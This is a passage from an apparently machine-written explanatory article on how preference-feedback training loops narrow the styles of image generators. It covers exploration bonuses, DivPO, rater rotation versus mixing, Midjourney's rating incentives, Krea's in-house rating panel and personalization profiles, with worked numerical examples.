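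*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loop may not need a bonus. In its method, the model follows its current best estimate, and every update keeps the same reference model. The penalty then limits how far any optimal model can be from the reference, so ordinary sampling still finds the responses that matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, however, the guarantee contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. This fits with the warning about weak penalties in the XPO paper. Ten rounds of retraining on picks correspond to a β of 0.1, so exploration should help most in long loops.

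Finding the raters' favorite may also take much less data than learning how they rank everything else. Kang (2026) proved in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if the best response beats every alternative by a clear margin, the chance of misidentifying it falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) similarly found that once each round has enough ratings, given the starting model's coverage, the number of further rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. A developer who cares only about the top style may not need special exploration.

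### Why exploration doesn't protect less popular styles

Exploration teaches a model what raters like, but it doesn't preserve the kinds of output they like less. XPO's optimum is the usual KL-penalized solution, which produced paintings 98% of the time in the dog example with β at 0.25. XPO can reach that solution with fewer ratings, but the result is just as uniform.

A bonus for uncertainty protects a style only temporarily. In a version of DEPO's formula with a single feature, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier pairs that differed in that feature. It falls to 16% of its starting value after 40 such pairs and to 7% after 200. A neglected style gets extra attention until the developer knows how much raters like it. If raters like it slightly less than the alternatives, selection then reduces it as before.

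The fixed exploration budget doesn't do much better. Suppose a style appears 40 times and wins 40% of its comparisons, which gives it 16 of the 10,000 picks. If the developer trains on all the picks and the other 9,000 pairs come from the current generator, the style settles at about 0.6% of the output, and few users would ever see it.

Exploration can even speed up narrowing. In the earlier example, a well-liked fourth style started at one output in a million and needed about 65 rounds to catch up with style A. Raters choose it over A 55% of the time, so about 400 direct comparisons would be enough to suggest that they prefer it. If the developer then raises the new style to 10% of the output, with A at 36%, it overtakes A within seven rounds. Style C's share falls by 45% per round relative to the new style, compared with 33% relative to A. Raters get a style they prefer, but the output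 becomes uniform much sooner.

Few experiments have both run exploration over several rounds and measured variety. One is *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced SEIKO, a method that adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. The table compares three exploration methods with baselines without a bonus.

| Experiment | Rounds | Success, without → with bonus | Variety, without → with bonus |
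|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, protein design (*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*) | 4 | Value: 3.62 → 3.84 or 3.87 | Distance between proteins: 2.4 → 2.6 or 2.2 |
| Three bonuses, text (Li and colleagues) | 3 | Win rate for one model: 78.4% → 79.7–81.0% | Distinct two-word sequences: 0.270 → 0.269–0.274 |
| DEPO, text (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Win rate: 72.5% → 74.1% | Breadth of the rated pairs: 0.73 → 0.81 |

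Success rose in all three experiments, but output variety either hardly changed or rose in some cases and fell in others. DEPO broadened the evidence available to the model, as exploration is meant to do, but its measure covers only the rated pairs, so it doesn't show whether the final model's answers were more varied.

SEIKO's image experiment used 15,360 scores from an aesthetic scorer, collected over four rounds. The better version of SEIKO scored 8.17, against 6.24 for the baseline. The baseline also lacked SEIKO's KL penalty, so the bonus may not account for the whole gain. The paper doesn't report image diversity, but in the comparison by Kang, Lee and colleagues described earlier, SEIKO's images were much less varied than another method's.

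### Rewarding variety itself

To preserve variety among outputs that raters like about equally, the training objective has to reward it. The method of Lanchantin and colleagues, DivPO, does this by changing which pairs DPO trains on:

1. Generate a pool of responses to one prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses that score close to the top in one group and those that score close to the bottom in another.
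3. From the top group, choose the most unusual response as the preferred one.
4. From the bottom group, choose the most typical response as the rejected one.
5. Train on this pair with ordinary DPO.

A setting called ρ determines how far below the best score a response can fall and still be in the top group. At 30%, the limit is 30% of the score range. The developer can define "unusual" as having a low probability under the model or containing rare words, for example. For images, it could mean being far from the rest of the pool in an encoder that represents style.

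In one test, the model invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward checked only the format, so it favored no name over another. Lanchantin and colleagues counted the distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid outputs. Ordinary DPO, trained on a fixed set of the initial model's responses, averaged 20.4%. When training continued on the current model's responses, DPO averaged 8.5% and DivPO averaged 54.1%. DivPO's share was therefore 45.6 percentage points higher, or more than six times as large, although the abstract describes it as 45.6% more diverse.

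This is also some of the most direct evidence that training on fresh outputs can narrow a model more than training on old ones. But it comes from a single prompt, and the narrowing can't be due to raters' taste in names, because no one expressed a preference among them.

In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. When another model turned the words into full stories, those based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was 2.3% lower.

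DivPO protects only outputs that score well enough. Suppose all images in a style have the same reward, and styles A, B and C have rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. At the highest setting tested, 50%, the top group contains A and B. Style C always has the lowest reward, so DivPO never chooses it as the preferred example, however rare it becomes. The developer would need reference data to keep style C.

DivPO also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it may not counteract a house style that appears across prompts. That would require measuring diversity across outputs from many prompts together. A diversity reward doesn't have to involve pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues mention an earlier music generator that used reinforcement learning to reward pieces for differing from one another.

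### Scoring the best of several outputs

Gwern's proposal, described earlier, is to judge a generator by the best image in a batch. Suppose generator X's images have an average score of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and generator Y's have an average of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best image in a batch has these average scores:

| Images in the batch | Generator X | Generator Y |
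|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

X wins 67% of comparisons between single images, so a company that tests versions this way would release X. But the two generators are about equally good for users who see four images at a time, and Y is much better for someone who makes a hundred images and keeps one.

This objective rewards a spread in quality, so a generator could score well by making the same kind of picture with widely varying success. Variety of style can help when users have different tastes. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied only by glossy images and 30% only by plain ones. If each user sees one image, an all-glossy generator satisfies 70% of them, while one that makes 70% glossy and 30% plain images satisfies 58%. If each user sees four images and needs to like only one, the all-glossy generator still satisfies 70%, but the mixed one satisfies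 92%.

For this to work, the developer has to record whose taste each score represents. A single reward model that blends all users' tastes would score the glossy image higher for everyone, and the all-glossy generator would again get the higher best-of-four score.

When good outputs are rare, exploration can make a model more likely to produce at least one in several attempts. Li and colleagues trained a language model on math problems it had failed to solve in two tries, then counted how many test problems it solved at least once in 16 tries. The average over three test sets rose from 56.9% with ordinary DPO to about 62% with the exploration bonuses. Math answers are either right or wrong, so this result doesn't show that exploration would make images more varied.

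Training a model directly for the best of a batch is harder than training it for the average. Gwern points out that simply taking the maximum gives an objective that isn't differentiable, and standard training methods rely on gradients. A reply to the post suggests a smooth approximation. A developer can use the measure to compare two versions of a model without solving this problem. People choose the best of 20 images from each version, and the developer compares the winners.

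## Changing who does the rating

Exploration changes which images raters see. A developer can also change the raters, by replacing them or alternating between groups from one round to the next. This is called rater rotation, and developers hope that people with different tastes will pick the styles that earlier raters neglected.

### New raters with the same tastes

Replacing raters with others from the same population changes nothing on average. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* extends the curation formula to raters who differ. Each rating uses a shared reward r plus a random deviation ε. With very many candidates, one round multiplies an output's share by Q(x) divided by the generator's average of Q, where

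Q(x) = exp(r(x)) × average of exp(ε(x)) over the raters

Q depends only on the population, so a thousand new users drawn at random from that population should have the same effect as the previous thousand.

The second factor in the formula favors outputs that divide people, because those who love an output pick it often enough to outweigh those who dislike it. Suppose two pictures have the same average reward. Raters agree on the first, but half of them score the second one unit above its average and the other half score it one unit below. The average of exp(ε) for the second picture is then 1.54, so its share grows each round by a factor 54% larger than the first's.

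Fresh raters do reduce the effect of luck, which can matter a lot in a long loop. The same paper proves that without reference data, small changes in the rewards can lead to a different end state. Suppose two styles are equally popular overall, but the gap between the rewards a person gives them has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. In a random panel of 100 people, the average will typically favor one style by about 0.05. If the same panel rates for ten rounds, the gap adds up to about 0.5, which moves an even split to roughly 62:38. With a new panel each round, the gaps partly cancel, and the typical result is about 54:46.

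### Alternating between groups with different tastes

The result for groups with different tastes is a derivation from the curation formula, not an experiment. With very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's relative share by exp(r), using the reward of whichever group is rating. After t rounds, the new share is therefore proportional to

starting share × exp(t × average reward over the rounds)

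The order of the groups does not affect the final generator. Ten alternating rounds give the same generator as one KL-penalized optimization of the groups' average reward with β at 0.1, by the equivalence that Ferbach and colleagues found.

Suppose a generator makes ink drawings, oil paintings and watercolors equally often. Group A gives ink drawings a reward of 0.4, oil paintings 0 and watercolors 0.3. Group B gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.3. Neither group ranks watercolors first, but watercolors average 0.3 across the two groups, while the other two styles average 0.2.

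| Who rates | Rounds | Ink drawings | Oil paintings | Watercolors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Groups A and B in turn | 10 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Groups A and B in turn | 20 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| Group A only | 10 | 72% | 1% | 27% |

Rotation prevents either group's favorite from taking over, but the output still becomes uniform because the compromise, watercolor, takes over instead. That may be acceptable here, since each group would choose its own favorite over a watercolor only 52% of the time.

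In practice, long turns are riskier than short ones. If group A rated for twenty rounds before group B started, oil paintings would fall to 0.03% of the output. A sample of 2,500 picks would then have almost a 50% chance of containing none, and a generator trained on it might lose the style before group B, which likes oil paintings, could rate any.

### Letting both groups rate in every round

A developer with access to both groups could instead let them rate in the same round. Falahati and colleagues describe their method as alternating between rewards, but they draw a reward at random for each pick, so both preferences influence every round. Their proof that two favorites can survive together therefore doesn't apply to rotation between rounds.

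Mixing groups of raters within a round favors divisive styles more than rotating the groups between rounds, because mixing averages the groups' effects while rotation multiplies them. Suppose group A's picks would triple a style's share and group B's picks would cut it to a third. If the groups take turns, the two effects cancel. If each group supplies half of the picks in a round, the style's share is multiplied by the average of 3 and 1/3, which is about 1.67.

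The size of the improvement depends on how strong the preferences are. The table compares the earlier rewards with a version where preferences are stronger: each group gives its own favorite 2, the other group's favorite 0 and watercolors 1.2. All figures are for ten rounds with very many candidates.

| Preferences | Method | Ink drawings | Oil paintings | Watercolors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Groups take turns | 21% | 21% | 58% |
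| Weak | Both groups in every round | 24% | 24% | 53% |
| Strong | Groups take turns | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| Strong | Both groups in every round | 48% | 48% | 5% |

The compromise wins under both rotation and mixing when the groups' preferences are weak. When preferences are strong, mixing preserves both groups' favorites, but rotation leaves each favorite with only 11% of the output. Falahati and colleagues' proof covers only cases in which everything except the groups' favorites loses share in every round, and the example with weak preferences doesn't meet that condition.

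Mixing also protects a smaller group better. Suppose there are only ink drawings and oil paintings, and the strong preferences apply. If group A rates six rounds out of ten, oil paintings fall from half of the output to 2%. If group A instead supplies 60% of the picks in every round, oil paintings settle at about 37%.

This advantage depends on how many candidates users see. When users choose from a grid of four, watercolors still lose share in the strong example, but only by about 2% per round. Watercolors gain share when users choose between two candidates, even if both groups rate in every round. A company that collects only pairwise choices shouldn't expect a mixed crowd to protect distinct styles.

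Falahati and colleagues' additional experiments support mixing different preferences, at least in small tests. They first simulated two groups with different ideal points on a plane. When the points were less than about 2 units apart, the output merged into a compromise, and when they were farther apart, two separate clusters survived. They also ran 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, replacing human raters with three scorers: PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. With one scorer, the distance from real images (FID) rose to between 60 and 72. Mixing two kept it between 52 and 58, and mixing all three kept it near 44. The scorers were built for much larger pictures, so it is hard to know what preferences their scores reflect on tiny photographs, but the scores do differ, as real raters' might.

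They also retrained a small language model for 30 rounds on answers picked for helpfulness, safety or an even mix of the two. With the mix, about 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47–49% when they picked answers only for helpfulness or only for safety.

Neither these experiments nor those of Ferbach and colleagues rotate groups of raters between rounds. A field test would need the same raters to rate two copies of a generator, with the groups taking turns on one copy and rating together on the other. No such test with real users seems to be public, so the case against rotation depends on the formula.

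### When replacing raters can still help

Rotating raters can help when the current ones don't represent the users. Midjourney gives a free hour to each day's top 2,000 raters, which rewards quantity. It said it would use the ratings to improve its algorithms, fill its public Explore page and support personalization, so a bias among the heaviest raters could affect several parts of the service.

Suppose 2,000 heavy raters make 500 ratings each and choose the glossier image 65% of the time, while 50,000 other people make four ratings each and choose it 55% of the time. The heavy raters are 4% of the people but supply 83% of the ratings. The glossier image wins 63% of comparisons in the pooled data, but would win 55% if every person counted equally. This difference compounds over repeated rounds. If the output starts evenly split between glossy and plain images, after ten rounds with many candidates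 plain images would make up 0.4% of it under the pooled preference and about 10% under the equal one.

The developer can fix this while keeping the same raters. Capping each person at 20 ratings would lower the glossy image's win rate to 57% but discard 80% of the data. Dividing each rating's weight by its rater's total number of ratings would keep all the data and give everyone equal influence. It would also make the estimates noisier, because a few clicks from an occasional user would count as much as hundreds from a heavy one.

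Shorter sessions could reduce fatigue, since Gwern found it harder to resist glossy images after many ratings. A different interface might also help. Midjourney later let users build personalization profiles by scrolling through images and clicking on some, partly to spare them the anxiety of comparing images in pairs. The company said this should be faster and more accurate, but gave no measurements.

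Raters who have seen less of the generator's house style may also judge it differently, though not necessarily more harshly. If exposure draws people's tastes toward the generator's output, as in the model by Wei and colleagues, newcomers would counteract the drift. But if people tire of a style as they see more of it, newcomers would favor it more than long-standing users do.

Bad-faith ratings need a different response. A bot that clicks at random picks each style about as often as the generator makes it, so it slows selection without changing which styles are favored. A coordinated group that always picks the same kind of image has the same effect as raters who share a taste, and rotating the honest raters wouldn't remove it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a model under this kind of attack can still align with genuine users if its training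 includes real data and the attackers' rewards are positively correlated with the users' own.

### A small panel with a declared taste

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, rejected the idea of satisfying everyone's taste at once. In 2025, it released FLUX.1 Krea, an open image generator meant to avoid the shiny, soft-focus "AI look". *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), an essay about the release, quotes Krea's argument that if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both sets of ratings will lean too little toward either style to make them happy.

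The strong example above supports this when raters take turns, because each group would choose its own favorite over the compromise 69% of the time. With weak preferences, people would hardly notice the difference. Krea's argument depends on how strongly people disagree, and the essay gives no measurement of that. Krea limited its argument to taste and considered large, varied data helpful for anatomy, text rendering and prompt following, where there is a right answer. A developer could likewise have a broad crowd mark defects and a smaller panel choose between images without defects.

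The results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the panel. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, an announcement from the company behind the FLUX models, reports that the generator beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed one. Training toward a declared taste evidently doesn't have to reduce general approval much. But Guo and colleagues point out that Krea started from a raw version of FLUX rather than FLUX.1-dev, which had probably already had some aesthetic training. Part of the difference in look may come from the starting point.

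Krea kept the approach for its next generator. Lee, Millon and colleagues write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that all the human preference annotations were made by people inside the company who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. Such raters are well placed to notice a recurring flaw, but they are also the most exposed to the model's look, so a few outside raters would be a useful check.

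Selection can still narrow the output when the panel is better. Krea 2 includes a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description. Lee and colleagues trained it partly on scores for the resulting images, with a separate reward for variety among images from the same prompt. When they gradually reduced the variety reward, the expander soon collapsed toward less varied images, so they concluded that the reward had to stay active throughout training. The report gives no figures for the collapse, but it is a rare account of this problem from a company developing a commercial generator.

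### Personalization as many separate loops

A developer who wants to serve several tastes can record which group each rater belongs to and fit a reward model to each group. Averaging the models' scores would bring back the compromise. Training a separate generator on each group's reward model avoids it, but each reward model has less data. With ten equal groups, each reward model gets a tenth of the ratings, and its estimates have about three times the standard error of a pooled model's.

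Personalization extends this by treating each user as a group of one. In the ideal case, every user has a separate feedback loop. The weak example shows how this could affect variety. The table measures variety by the effective number of styles, the exponential of entropy, which is 3 when the three styles are equally common and 1 when only one remains.

| Rounds | One shared generator, groups taking turns | Separate generators: what one group sees | Separate generators: both groups' output combined |
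|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Separate loops keep the platform's total output more varied but give each group a narrower range of styles. After ten rounds, group A sees an oil painting only about once in 76 images, so its members would have little chance to discover that they had come to like oil paintings. The platform's gain in variety depends on how evenly tastes are divided. If 90% of users belonged to group A, the combined output after ten rounds would have 2.3 effective styles, compared with 2.1 for a shared generator that group A rated nine times out of ten.

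Midjourney's personalization, on by default in version 7, only partly resembles this. When the feature launched, The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reported that the service turns a user's ratings and likes into a code and appends it to the prompt. The code changes how a shared generator fills in what the prompt leaves open. If training on everyone's ratings has removed a style from that generator, a code probably can't bring it back. Separate loops can also affect one another when their outputs enter common training data, as happened with the warm and cool generators that Zhang and colleagues tested.

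Midjourney at first required at least 200 ratings or likes to create a profile. It later lowered the minimum to 40 and said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 would still improve it. According to *Midjourney V8 vs V7*, an independent guide, version 7 profiles still work in version 8.2, and there is no global profile for version 8. A user's older choices can therefore keep shaping their images after both the generator and their taste have changed.

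A personalization profile's contribution to an image is uncertain. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern estimated that one finished illustration contained fewer than 65 bits of his own choices. These included up to 13 bits from more than 9,000 personalization ratings, and up to 20 each from the prompt and from selecting among samples. He concluded that personalization could contribute as much as half a prompt. But the 13 bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of ratings, which doesn't measure how much the profile changed the image.

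Midjourney's announcements don't show whether personalization has made its total output more varied while making each user's less varied. Users can share their personalization codes, so an outside auditor could collect 50 of them and run the same 200 open prompts with each code and with personalization off. If images made with one code were less varied than the unpersonalized ones, but a sample of equal size drawn from all 50 codes was more varied, personalization would be having both effects. The auditor should recruit the users at random, because people who post their codes probably have more unusual tastes than most.

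Users can limit the narrowing themselves. Midjourney lets them keep several named profiles and make more than one the default. They can also personalize with a moodboard, a set of images they upload. The company says a more diverse moodboard leads the model to remix the uploaded images in more complex ways. A moodboard of outside work can introduce styles not covered by the ratings of someone who has rated only Midjourney's own pictures.
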